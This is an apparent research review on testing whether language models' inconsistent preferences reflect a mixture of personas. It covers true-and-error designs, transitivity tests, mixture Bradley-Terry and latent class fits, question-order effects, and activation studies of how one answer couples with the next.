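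To find out what distribution of tasks such a network had learned, the researchers had it generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 symbols each from an empty context. In the simplest case, the symbol frequencies in each sequence gave one estimate of a hidden task, and the researchers compared the distribution of these estimates with the known original. The equivalent for personas would be to ask many similar questions in each run and plot each run's share of A's. Two peaks would suggest two personas, while a single narrow peak would suggest one noisy chooser. For a commercial chatbot, though, there is no known distribution to compare the plot with, and experiments would have to test whether its answers are close to exchangeable.

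### Separating slips from changes of preference

Psychologists face a similar problem with people. If someone chooses the safe £50 on Monday and the gamble on Friday, their preference may have changed, or one of the answers may have been a slip. To separate these explanations, Michael Birnbaum's true-and-error design has people answer each question at least twice in the same session, usually with other questions in between. The design assumes that each person's true preference stays the same within a session, though preferences may differ between sessions or people. If someone answers the same question differently in one session, at least one answer must therefore be a slip.

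Let t be the share of sessions in which the true preference is A, and e the probability of a slip. In the basic version, slips are independent and equally likely in both directions, and e is less than 1/2. Then

P(A both times) = t(1 − e)² + (1 − t)e²

P(A then B) = P(B then A) = e(1 − e)

P(B both times) = te² + (1 − t)(1 − e)²

The rate of disagreement, 2e(1 − e), doesn't depend on t. In the two-persona example, the answers disagree in 9.5% of runs, which gives e = 0.05. The overall share of A then gives t = (0.59 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.6. The general method needed three answers, but two are enough here because both personas are assumed to have the same slip rate.

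Researchers can also test the model by asking two questions twice each, because the 16 possible answer patterns give 15 free proportions and the model has only five parameters. Three parameters describe the shares of the four possible combinations of true preferences, and two are the slip rates. If the questions were the choices between A and B and between C and D in Fishburn's example, the fitted shares would show which of the two populations was answering, even if its members sometimes slipped.

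The design also tells the mixture apart from randomness in the example with three options. If each run contains all three pairs twice, the mixture of A-B-C and C-B-A gives the same three answers both times in every run, while a model whose answers are random, like coin flips, does so in 12.5% of runs.

Replacing sessions with runs can mislead, because a language model can see its first answer when it answers again. Suppose a single chooser picks A with probability 0.59, and the second time it copies its first answer in 80% of runs and chooses afresh in the rest. Its two answers will differ in 9.7% of runs. The formulas would then wrongly give two personas with weights of 60% and 40% and a slip rate of about 5%.

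Deleting the first answer before asking again returns every run to the same state if nothing else differs between them. This removes any persona that the first answer had established, so the correlation between the first and second answers will be zero even for a perfect persona mixture.

One way around this is to have the model write something revealing first, such as a page about how its character spent the week. The researcher can then copy each conversation many times and ask the question once in every copy. Within one set of copies, no answer can influence another, so the proportion of A answers estimates p for that text. With an open-weight model that replies with a single letter, the logits give p directly. The variance of p between texts, divided by m(1 − m), is the correlation between two answers that share a text but are given in separate copies.

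## Mixture models fitted to model choices

If several characters produce the split in a language model's choices, a statistical model fitted to the answers might recover how many characters there are, what each prefers and how often each appears. Chawla and colleagues have made the most direct attempt at this, and conclude that several orderings describe a language model's preferences better than one ordering with noise. Their data show that one score per option with equal noise is too simple, but the evidence for several coherent orderings is much weaker. Their design also can't show whether an ordering lasts longer than a single answer.

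### Seven models and four tasks

The seven models have open weights and between 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model compared 50 items in pairs on each of four tasks, which makes 1,225 pairs per task:

- **Jokes:** which of two jokes is funnier.
- **Moral Machine:** which of two people a self-driving car should sacrifice. The items come from a large online experiment with human respondents.
- **Populations:** which of two US cities has more inhabitants.
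- **Half-lives:** which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

Each task had four versions of the system prompt, the instruction that precedes the question. Two of them gave the model a role, such as professional comedian in the joke task. With each version, the researchers presented every pair in both orders, labelled the items with random letters, and sampled repeatedly at the model's default temperature. Their analysis uses only how often the model chose each item over each of the others.

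### A test for one ranking

A single chooser with equal noise on every option has to satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then

P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)]

This follows because the share depends only on the gap between two scores, and the gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. So if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 70% of the time.

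Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of this condition in each set of three items, then averaged the shortfalls. Sampling error alone will produce some shortfall. To estimate how much, they calculated each item's average win rate against the other 49 and fitted a curve that predicts the result of a comparison from the difference between two such averages. The curve could take any shape that never decreased. They then simulated 1,000 data sets from this curve.

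The real shortfall was significantly larger than the simulated one for nearly every combination of model and task. It was also larger in each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The median excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 on city populations to 0.092 (about nine percentage points per set of three) for OLMo 3 on the moral dilemmas.

### One ranking with unequal noise

The test rules out equal, independent noise around one set of scores, but a single chooser can fail it if some options are noisier than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1.0, 0.9 and 0, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviations of 2, 0.1 and 0.1. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues use then gives

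P(A over B) = Φ(0.1/√4.01) = 0.52

P(B over C) = Φ(0.9/√0.02) ≈ 1.00

P(A over C) = Φ(1.0/√4.01) = 0.69

Strong stochastic transitivity requires the last figure to be about 1.00. The means have only one ranking, but the chooser is very unsure about A. The model of Mazeika and colleagues gives each outcome its own variance, so the test doesn't refute it, although Chawla and colleagues list it among the models that assume equal noise.

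Some of the data are harder to explain this way. With Gaussian noise, the option with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so the majority choices can't form a cycle. Yet GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman, by a wide margin, over the athlete. One chooser with independent noise could produce such a cycle only if the noise differed in shape between options. For example, three dice form a cycle if the first shows 2, 4 and 9, the second 1, 6 and 8, and the third 3, 5 and 7. All have a mean of 5, but the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times in nine.

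A more natural explanation is that the model compares different pairs by different criteria, perhaps profession for one pair and age for another. Chawla and colleagues mention comparison along several dimensions, correlated noise, and the pooling of different rankings as known sources of cycles, but they model only the pooling.

The test can also miss a persona mixture. In the earlier example, where a model follows A-B-C in 60% of runs and C-B-A in 40%, all three shares are 60%, which satisfies the condition exactly. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that a model has a single character.

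A stricter check would put mixtures themselves at risk. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so at most two of the three statements are true in any ranking. Under any mixture of rankings,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

If each of these shares were above two thirds, no set of personas with fixed weights could explain the cycle, however many there were.

### Wording and order

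Splitting the data by wording and order was meant to rule out effects of presentation, but splitting by order can itself cause violations. In each half, the item of each pair that comes earlier in the researchers' list is always shown in the same position. A tendency to favour the first option will then help an item against some opponents and hurt it against others.

Suppose the items are listed in the order Z, X, Y, and each pair is shown with the earlier-listed item first. The model has one set of scores, with X ahead of Y by 0.5 and Y ahead of Z by 1.5 on the log-odds scale, and it adds 1 to whichever item is shown first. It picks X over Y 82% of the time, Y over Z 62%, and X over Z only 73%, so it fails the test. It passes if each pair's results are averaged over both orders.

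The pooled data balance the two orders but mix the four wordings. Each of the eight separate conditions uses a single wording, but also a single order. Combining both orders within one wording would avoid both problems. This probably wouldn't remove all the violations, since some are large, but the published controls don't show how many would remain.

### The mixture Bradley–Terry model

Chawla and colleagues next fitted their mixture model, in which each component has its own Bradley–Terry scores and random-choice term. If component k has weight π(k) and chooses at random with probability α(k), the overall probability of choosing item i over item j is

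P(i over j) = Σₖ π(k) × { α(k)/2 + [1 − α(k)] × σ(θ(i,k) − θ(j,k)) }

where θ(i,k) is the score of item i in component k. With 50 items, one component has 50 free parameters, namely 49 score differences and one α. Five components have 254 parameters, including four free weights, to fit 1,225 choice shares.

The fit was Bayesian, so it combined the data with prior assumptions about the parameters. One of these priors favoured having few components with substantial weight, with a maximum of five. An algorithm then drew 16,000 sets of parameters in proportion to how plausible they were given the priors and the data.

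Since components can have very unequal weights, the researchers report an effective number instead of a plain count:

effective number = exp[−Σₖ π(k) × ln π(k)]

Two equal components give 2, while weights of 99% and 1% give 1.06. For the human answers to the moral dilemmas, the weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, which gives 2.57. The results were as follows, with an asterisk marking fits that did not converge well:

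| Chooser | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS (20B) | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 (12B) | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 (7B) | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 (35B) | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
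| People | 2.57 | – | – | – |

DeepSeek-R1's 4.89 components on the moral dilemmas and OLMo 3's 4.86 on city populations are close to the maximum of five, so a higher limit might well have produced more. The published interval for DeepSeek-R1, 4.86 to 4.91, looks precise only because the mixture model couldn't have a sixth component.

The method is also less reliable in this range. Chawla and colleagues tested it on artificial data with known components. They describe recovery as faithful for up to four components and worse for five, although the simulations they list used one, two, three and five. Recovery also failed when random choices dominated, or when there were many components with similar scores. All the artificial data came from the mixture model, so the simulations don't show how many components the method would report if something else had produced the choices.

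The component counts in the table are also hard to reconcile with the transitivity test. A mixture with one component always satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, even with the random-choice term. Yet the mixture fitted to OLMo 3's answers about half-lives had one component, although those answers had a median excess shortfall of 0.077, one of the largest in the study. DeepSeek-R1 had a shortfall of 0.021 on the same task, and its fitted mixture had 4.08 components. So some of the largest violations have a cause that the fitted mixture doesn't capture, or the random-choice term absorbed the differences between orderings.

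### Moral outlooks and misplaced cities

The components are easiest to interpret in the human answers to the moral dilemmas. In the largest component (59% weight), the choices tend to protect children and pregnant women. In the second (26%), they protect law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives, at the expense of children and pregnant women. Chawla and colleagues don't interpret the third (15%). The weights are shares of comparisons, not of people, because the analysis doesn't use information about which answers came from the same person.

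Gemma 4 has a single component resembling the largest human one, with a rank correlation of 0.68. It spares children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Gemma 3, an earlier, smaller model in the same family, has two components that match neither of the main human outlooks. One of them spares a pregnant woman but sacrifices a child in a stroller.

If a component represents a persona, its preferences should make some sense together, and it's hard to say what sort of character would hold both of these views. Gemma 3 may have unusual values, or the component may just be a group of answers that a single ranking predicts badly.

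The factual tasks make the second possibility more likely. Four of the seven models had more than two effective components on city populations, and explaining uncertainty about a city's size doesn't require several characters. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third in two components, with weights of 29% and 12%, and forty-first in the largest one. Chawla and colleagues call such persistent errors about particular items structured confusion. For the moral dilemmas and jokes, they interpret the components as different value systems.

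But the same formula produced both sets of components, and nothing in the fit itself tells confusion from conflicting values. The example with unequal noise shows how one uncertain item can create several orderings. The shares of 0.52, 1.00 and 0.69 are exactly what a mixture of three error-free rankings would give:

- A-B-C with a weight of 0.52
- B-A-C with a weight of 0.17
- B-C-A with a weight of 0.31

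The effective number of components is 2.7, although the original chooser had one set of mean utilities. The rankings differ only in the position of A, much as Denver's position varies between DeepSeek-R1's components.

A persona should shift the positions of many items at once. If a model sometimes protects people of high status, it should favor both the doctor and the executive in the same runs, whereas if it's unsure about each of them, their positions should vary independently. As in Fishburn's example, comparisons from separate runs can't distinguish these two cases.

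### Predicting pairs left out of the fit

More components always allow a closer fit, so Chawla and colleagues checked whether they also improve predictions. They divided the pairs into five groups. For each group in turn, they left out all its comparisons, fitted the model to the other four groups, and predicted the missing win rates. They then measured the mean squared error of the predictions.

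The mixture matched or beat both single-component models (with and without the random-choice term) in most combinations of language model and task. The gains were largest for half-lives and moral dilemmas. This is good evidence that one score per item leaves out something systematic, since a mixture that had only fitted noise would predict new pairs worse.

However, the comparison used models with equal noise for every item. A fairer comparison would use a model with one mean and one variance per item, as in *Utility Engineering*. That model would need about 100 parameters instead of 254 and could represent Denver with a single high-variance utility. If the mixture still predicted better, that would be much stronger evidence for several orderings.

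The improvements also don't follow the number of components very closely. Chawla and colleagues say the advantage is small or absent for city populations and jokes because those fits have nearly one component, but their table lists 4.86 components for OLMo 3 on populations and 3.12 for Gemma 4 on jokes. At least some of the extra components seem to add little to the predictions.

The benefits of a mixture may not show up in single comparisons. *Model fit vs prediction performance* (2025) compared choice models with and without mixing on data with several choices per person, scoring each model on whole sequences and on single choices. For one flexible kind of mixture, almost none of the improvement in fitting sequences carried over to single choices. The loss was largest for latent class models, which divide people into a few groups. A persona mixture should likewise be most useful for predicting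 a run's later answers from its earlier ones, which the held-out test didn't measure.

### Prompt wording as a possible source of components

Chawla and colleagues fitted the mixture to answers pooled over all four wordings. They repeated the transitivity test within each wording but report no mixture fitted to a single wording.

This is a serious gap because half of the prompts gave the model a role. Suppose a model always ranked the jokes one way when told it was a comedian and another way when given no role. The pooled data would contain two orderings with weights of 50% each, so the effective number of components would be exactly 2, even though every run with the same prompt gave the same answers.

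GPT-OSS has an effective number of 2.00 on jokes and 1.99 on half-lives, which is what two equal components would give. This may be a coincidence, and three unequal components can also have an effective number of 2. Refitting the mixture to one wording at a time would show whether the same components still appear, and it would take little work compared with collecting the answers.

Chawla and colleagues concede three other limitations. Their data can't distinguish several orderings from correlated noise, in which some items' scores rise and fall together. A more flexible formula might account for influences such as presentation order. They also have no independent evidence that the components exist, but suggest looking for it in the models' written reasoning or internal activations. They claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings, and make no claim about the mechanism.

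The most important limitation for persona mixtures is built into the model. It draws a component afresh for every comparison, so the likelihood of the data has the form

Π (over comparisons) Σₖ π(k) × P(choice | k)

The likelihood would be the same whether a character lasted for a whole conversation or changed with every question. The study therefore doesn't test persistence, which distinguishes a persona mixture from a random preference model.

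### Fitting classes to whole runs

A latent class model can test persistence if each run contains several answers. Its likelihood uses the same ingredients in a different arrangement:

Π (over runs) Σₖ w(k) × Π (over answers in the run) P(answer | k)

Here w(k) is the mixing weight of class k. The class stays the same throughout a run, so the mixture model can learn from which answers occur together.

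Researchers usually fit mixture models with an algorithm called expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess about the classes, then alternates between estimating the probability that each run belongs to each class and using those probabilities to update the classes.

Take the earlier personas X and Y, which pick A with probability 0.95 and 0.05 and have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and ask three questions per run. Suppose a researcher who doesn't know these values guesses that there are two equally common classes, which pick A with probability 0.7 and 0.3. For simplicity, these probabilities are the same for all three questions. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a run belongs to class 1. For a run with three A's, it is 0.7³/(0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.927. The full results are:

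| Number of A's in the run | Share of runs | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.4% | 0.927 |
| 2 | 8.4% | 0.700 |
| 1 | 5.8% | 0.300 |
| 0 | 34.3% | 0.073 |

The second calculation treats each run as belonging partly to both classes. The new weight of class 1 is 0.578, the average of the last column weighted by the share of runs. The new probability that class 1 picks A is 0.903, the share of A's among the answers when each run is counted in proportion to its probability of belonging to class 1. The same calculation for class 2 gives 0.161.

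A second round moves the weight to 0.589 and the probabilities to 0.953 and 0.071. Further rounds bring the estimates to the true values of 0.6, 0.95 and 0.05.

The algorithm's result depends on its starting guess. If both classes start with the same probabilities, every run is equally typical of both, and the algorithm can never separate them. Other poor guesses can lead to a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Song and Hong, who sorted descriptions of fictional characters into classes, therefore started their preliminary fits from 500 random guesses and their final ones from 1,000.

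The first calculation is also useful on its own. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (Wang, Wu and Zeevi, 2026) uses it to work out which of a fixed list of AI personas a human user most resembles. A language model reads each persona's description and supplies that persona's answer probabilities in advance, so the method doesn't need to estimate the classes from the user's answers. The same approach could work for a model's own runs, leaving only the weights to estimate, but it would miss any persona that wasn't on the list.

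### How many classes

Adding a class never makes the best possible fit worse, so researchers need a reason to stop. Two common criteria are

AIC = 2m − 2 ln L

BIC = m ln n − 2 ln L

where m is the number of parameters, n the number of runs and L the maximum likelihood. Lower values are better. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025), a survey of how people use chatbots to learn, used both to choose four classes of learner.

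In the two-persona example, the second class adds four parameters if each question has its own answer probabilities. With 20 runs, these parameters raise BIC by 4 × ln 20 ≈ 12, while the better fit lowers it by about 32 on average. If persona Y had a weight of only 0.01, it would take about 500 runs for BIC to favour two classes on average.

Other researchers test whether an extra class improves the fit by more than chance would. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe et al., 2026), an analysis of nine survey questions, took a significant result on either of two tests as support for keeping another class. With large samples, this kind of rule can keep adding classes. Song and Hong had a million records, so they decided beforehand that statistical significance alone would not justify adding a class. They asked whether the added class showed a new combination of features, and looked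 more closely at any class with a share below 5%.

A latent class model can find classes where there are no distinct groups. It attributes all association between answers to class membership, so association from any other source may produce an extra class. Suppose two of the three questions are paraphrases, and a single noisy chooser always answers them alike. The fit will find one class with answer A to both and another with answer B to both. These classes would have the same mix of answers to the third question, whereas different personas should differ on it too. Song and Hong checked for associations left over within classes by comparing observed and predicted frequencies for each pair of features.

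Smooth variation causes a similar problem. If runs range continuously from very cautious to very bold, the best-fitting mixture may have two classes in a small sample and three or four in a larger one. The classes would summarize the spread reasonably well, but they would not be separate characters with gaps between them.

### The closest existing fits to repeated answers

No published study seems to have fitted a latent class model to many runs of one language model with the same prompt and temperature. The closest study, *Who is More Bayesian* (Mu, Rawat and colleagues, 2025), fitted a finite mixture to whole series of answers.

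They gave models a task from experiments with people. Two bingo cages, A and B, contain different proportions of two kinds of ball. The subject learns how likely each cage was to be selected, sees a sample from the selected one, and has to say which cage the sample came from. In the main version, the sample had six balls, and two thirds of the balls in cage A were of one kind, compared with half in cage B. The best strategy is to combine the initial probability with the evidence from the sample using Bayes' rule.

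Each artificial "subject" was a version of GPT run at a particular temperature on a series of these problems. Mu and colleagues let the types of subject differ in how they weighed the two kinds of information and in how much noise they had. They added types until the fit stopped improving significantly or AIC stopped falling.

On the six-ball task, the mixture model found two types for GPT-3.5, one each for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and three for the human subjects. GPT-3.5's less noisy type had an average temperature of 0.43, about half that of the other type. The researchers had varied the temperature to imitate differences between people, so the fit largely recovered a setting they already knew.

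The method found a real difference without being given that information, which is encouraging. But the result isn't evidence of personas, and it shows how easily a class can reflect the experimenter's settings. The number of types also depended on the task and the algorithm. When Mu and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of choices, a related algorithm that assigns each subject to its most likely type found two types for all three GPT versions. For GPT-4o, the noisier type again had about twice the average temperature of the other.

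*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) reports data much closer to what a test of persona mixtures requires. Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against each kind of opponent, at temperature 0.7 in the main experiment.

One study used a finite-mixture method to score known strategies on how well they explained each game. These included tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, and grim trigger, which cooperates until the first betrayal and then never again. But the study fixed the strategies in advance and reports scores averaged over the games. An average can't distinguish a model that played tit for tat in half of the games and grim trigger in the rest from one that played something in between every time, though the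 scores for individual games might.

Even these games would need careful analysis. The opponents moved at random, so no two games had quite the same history, and the model received a record of its earlier moves before each new one. If it tended to repeat them, this habit could look like a lasting character in the fit, as with the Pólya urn.

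## Several questions in one conversation

To find out whether a persona lasts, a researcher has to ask several questions in one run and repeat the run many times. A persona mixture should make the answers correlate across runs, as in the earlier two-question example. The researcher also needs to ask each question alone in separate runs. Those answers are independent, so they give a baseline of zero correlation, and they show how often the model picks each option without earlier questions.

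### The joint distribution of two answers

With an open-weight model that replies with a single letter, the researcher doesn't need to sample any answers. The joint probability of two answers is

P(a₁, a₂) = P(a₁) × P(a₂ | a₁)

and the logits give both factors.

Suppose the first question offers £50 for certain (A) or a gamble on £120 (B), and the second offers a fixed-rate mortgage (A) or a variable-rate one (B). The model gives the safe £50 a probability of 0.6. The researcher writes that answer into the conversation, adds the mortgage question, and finds that the fixed rate has a probability of 0.8. With the gamble written in instead, the fixed rate has a probability of 0.3. The joint probabilities are then:

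- safe £50 and fixed rate: 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48
- safe £50 and variable rate: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- gamble and fixed rate: 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12
- gamble and variable rate: 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28

The fixed rate has an overall probability of 0.60, and the correlation between the answers is (0.48 − 0.36)/0.24 = 0.5.

If the model also picks the fixed rate 60% of the time in the runs that ask only the mortgage question, the result fits a persona mixture. If it does so only 45% of the time, asking about the gamble first has changed the average answer. A mixture with fixed weights can't explain that, because asking a question doesn't change how common each persona is.

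To get the full joint distribution for ten questions in a fixed order, a researcher has to read the probabilities in 1,023 contexts. Taking the questions two at a time, in both orders, requires only 190. If the model writes out its reasoning, the researcher has to sample whole runs, because many different reasoning texts can come before the same answer.

### When one answer pulls the next

The main rival explanation for such a correlation is that an earlier answer makes later ones more like it. The economist James Heckman, writing on panel data (repeated observations of the same people), called this state dependence. For example, people who were unemployed last year are more likely to be unemployed this year. This may be because they differ in lasting ways from people who had jobs (heterogeneity), or because unemployment itself makes it harder to find work (state dependence).

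A model with no personas could produce exactly the probabilities in the mortgage example. Suppose it repeats its previous letter half the time and otherwise answers the mortgage question afresh, choosing A with probability 0.6. It then chooses A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 after an A and 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 after a B.

With people, an experiment could in principle separate the two explanations. If employers laid off workers at random and the layoffs had no effect on later employment, the correlation in ordinary data would have to come from lasting differences between workers. Forcing an answer on a language model can't separate them. The model's state depends only on the text, so it responds to an inserted A exactly as it would to an A it had chosen.

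In a strict causal sense, then, any correlation between two answers in an ordinary run is state dependence. It is more useful to ask whether an earlier answer affects later ones as evidence about a character should. Choosing the safe £50 is some evidence of a cautious character, who would probably also prefer a fixed rate, but having just written the letter A is no reason to write it again.

### Swapping the order

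Under a persona mixture, the joint distribution of two answers is the same whichever question comes first. Copying usually fails this test if the model answers the two questions differently when it sees each one alone. Suppose the copying model picks the fixed rate only 20% of the time when asked about the mortgage alone, and everything else stays the same:

| Gamble question | Mortgage question | Gamble question first | Mortgage question first |
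|---|---|---|---|
| Safe £50 | Fixed rate | 36% | 16% |
| Safe £50 | Variable rate | 24% | 24% |
| Gamble | Fixed rate | 4% | 4% |
| Gamble | Variable rate | 36% | 56% |

No persona mixture with fixed weights can produce both columns. In the original example, the copying model would have passed the test because it chose A 60% of the time on both questions. The test therefore needs questions with clearly different choice splits.

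A weaker test, the quantum question (QQ) equality from a theory of order effects in human surveys, requires only that the two answers match equally often in both orders. The copying model passes this test because its letters match 72% of the time in either order. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, proves that repetition can satisfy the equality exactly. In tests on language models, changing which label stood for which answer altered several of the results, and the results did not identify a single mechanism. Kang recommends balancing the labels and excluding questions where a model's answers are nearly certain.

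Order also provides a test of coupling, the shift in the log-odds of the second answer when the first answer changes. In terms of the joint distribution, with A and B as the options, it is

coupling = ln { P(A, A) × P(B, B) / [P(A, B) × P(B, A)] }

This formula is symmetric in the two questions, so under a persona mixture the coupling must be the same in both orders, however many personas there are. For the copying model in the table, the coupling is 2.60 with the gamble question first and 2.23 with the mortgage question first.

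A model that fails these tests may still have personas. People have lasting characters, yet the order of survey questions still affects their answers. A model could likewise have both a persona mixture and a tendency to copy.

### Reverse-worded and unrelated questions

The simplest defence against copying is to vary which answer expresses which trait. If the cautious option is A in one question and B in the next, a model with a cautious persona switches from A to B, while a model that copies its previous answer repeats A. Personality questionnaires do this with reverse-worded items, so an anxious person should agree with "I worry about things" and disagree with "I keep my cool".

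Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, use a formula that separates traits from such habits. Respondent i's answer to item j is

x(i, j) = m + k(j) × [θ(i) − m] + b(i) + e(i, j)

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, b is a tendency to agree or disagree with everything, and e is noise. The sign k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-worded ones. If θ and b vary independently, the covariance between a respondent's average answers to the two kinds of item is

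Var(b) − Var(θ)

A negative correlation therefore means that respondents differ more in the trait than in the habit, and a positive one means the opposite.

Meyer and colleagues treat each model as one respondent, but the same test could treat each run of one model as a respondent. Suppose half the runs have a trait score of 4 on a five-point scale and half have a score of 2, so Var(θ) = 1. If runs also differ in their tendency to agree by half a point in either direction, Var(b) = 0.25 and the covariance is −0.75, which would indicate differences in the trait.

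But a model may disagree with "I keep my cool" only because its earlier claim to be a worrier is still in the conversation. Reverse wording doesn't rule this out, since the model can stay consistent without knowing anything else about the character. Questions with a less obvious link to worrying are a better test. A worrier might, for instance, arrive at the airport three hours early or read the small print on a train ticket.

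Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that models can look more consistent than they are when it is obvious what a question measures. Eight open-weight models gave similar scores to standard questionnaire items about the same value or trait. This consistency weakened when the researchers reworded the items to make the trait less obvious, and disappeared when they measured the probabilities of prewritten replies to 104 real user queries. The researchers argue that the models recognise what an item measures and answer in a socially desirable way. They compared each model's overall scores, not correlations across runs, but a test for personas needs to guard against the same problem.

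Questions unrelated to character provide another control. A researcher could tell the model to answer as a person and ask whether their house number is even. The answer is almost unrelated to that person's attitude to risk, so under a persona mixture it should have no coupling with the answer to the gamble question. If the model tends to repeat its previous yes or no, the two answers would still be coupled.

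If the personas are supposed to resemble people, a researcher can also compare the correlations with those from a survey that asked people the same questions. Among the 20,993 people in Meyer and colleagues' reference sample, the correlation between ordinary and reverse-worded items ranges from −0.69 for agreeableness to −0.82 for neuroticism. A mixture of human-like personas should produce similar correlations. Personas unlike people could produce different ones and still be coherent.

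### A forced first answer in 22 models

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) measured couplings in 22 open-weight models with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. Nineteen were instruction-tuned and three were base models.

The questions cover 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups, and every subject in a category gets the same six yes/no questions. For chess, they include whether it is a sport, whether it is a game and whether it is dangerous. Armstrong paired each question with each of the other five in both orders, which gives 30 ordered pairs per subject and 3,600 in total.

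In the main experiment, the system prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong then asked one question, inserted Yes or No as the model's reply, and asked another. If ℓ is the log-odds of Yes, the coupling is

κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

The two conversations differ in exactly one token, so that token must cause any difference in the model's response.

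Changing the inserted answer shifted the probability of a second Yes by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model. These averages measure only the size of the shift. Its direction varied between models, with 12% of the couplings positive in one model and all of them positive in another.

Armstrong examined the models' internal states to see how the answer has this effect. A network represents each token as a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. Armstrong subtracted the list for No from the list for Yes and called the result the question's commitment direction. Pairs of questions with similar directions tended to have more positive couplings, with a rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.85 depending on the model.

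Averaging the commitment directions over many questions gives one shared direction, g. Armstrong removed its influence by replacing each internal state h with

h − (h·g − m)g

where g has length 1 and m is the average value of h·g in ordinary text. Applied throughout a range of layers, this removed nearly all of the coupling. In the instruction-tuned models, between −3% and 15% remained, compared with 75% to 106% after the same operation on a random direction. In the base models, between −15% and 15% remained. A negative figure means that the effect slightly reversed.

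Armstrong also added a fixed amount of g to the internal state at the first answer, which makes it more like a Yes. The last column of the table shows how often this moved the second answer towards No.

| Model | Positive couplings | Average change in probability of Yes | Coupling left after removing g | Questions moved towards No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 100% | 0.71 | 6% | 0% |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 74% | 0.07 | −15% | 0% |
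| Qwen3 4B | 52% | 0.17 | 3% | 14% |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 | 12% | 0.17 | 3% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 63% | 0.09 | 15% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44% | 0.09 | 13% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 93% | 0.15 | 10% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 48% | 0.09 | −3% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19% | 0.17 | 2% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 0.06 | 10% | – |
| Gemma 2 27B | 47% | 0.07 | 0% | 42% |

The system prompt could also change the direction of the effect. Armstrong repeated the measurements on six models with a prompt describing a helpful assistant. In Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, the share of positive couplings rose from 12% to 81%, and the network components that had carried the effect under the survey prompt now acted in the opposite direction. In the other five models, the share changed by at most about 17 percentage points.

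Removing g had side effects. When Armstrong removed it at every token, Gemma 2 27B's perplexity on ordinary text rose to 15 times its original level, meaning the model predicted the text much less well. Leaving the first token of the context unchanged prevented most of this damage. Even then, 40% of the answers to single questions flipped in Qwen3 1.7B and 34% in Qwen3 4B. Armstrong concludes that g carries part of a model's general disposition to say yes or no.

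### Persona inference or a yes/no habit

If models simply followed their previous yes or no, every coupling would be positive. All couplings were positive in the smallest Qwen3 model and nearly all were in the base version of Mistral, but this was not the case for any other model. For all three base models, the instruction-tuned version had a smaller share of positive couplings, so later training seems to weaken this habit or replace it with something else.

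Persona inference doesn't explain the results well either. Suppose there are two personas who differ at least slightly on all six questions about a subject. The coupling between two questions is positive if the same persona is more likely to say Yes to both, and negative otherwise. The share of positive couplings is lowest when each persona is more likely than the other to say Yes to three of the questions, which makes 6 of the 15 pairs, or 40%, positive. Eight of the 22 models had a share below 40%. More than two personas could produce such a share, but only with odd combinations of opinions.

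In Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507, some of the couplings must be odd by human standards. Five of the six questions about social groups ask about good qualities, such as whether most members of a profession are honest, trustworthy or competent. Someone who thinks well of a profession would tend to say yes to all five, so at least ten of the 15 pairs, or two thirds, should have positive couplings. But these questions account for about a quarter of all pairs, and even if they included every positive coupling in the model, only about 47% of their couplings would be positive. Calling a profession honest must therefore sometimes make the model less likely to call it trustworthy or competent.

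The change of system prompt points the same way. In a mixture of two personas with weights w and 1 − w, the covariance between two answers is

w(1 − w) × (difference between the personas on q₁) × (difference on q₂)

Changing the weights can make this larger or smaller but can't change its sign. A mixture of characters could explain the reversal only if the survey prompt and the assistant prompt brought up different characters with nearly opposite patterns of opinion. It seems more likely that the prompt changed how the model used its previous yes or no answer.

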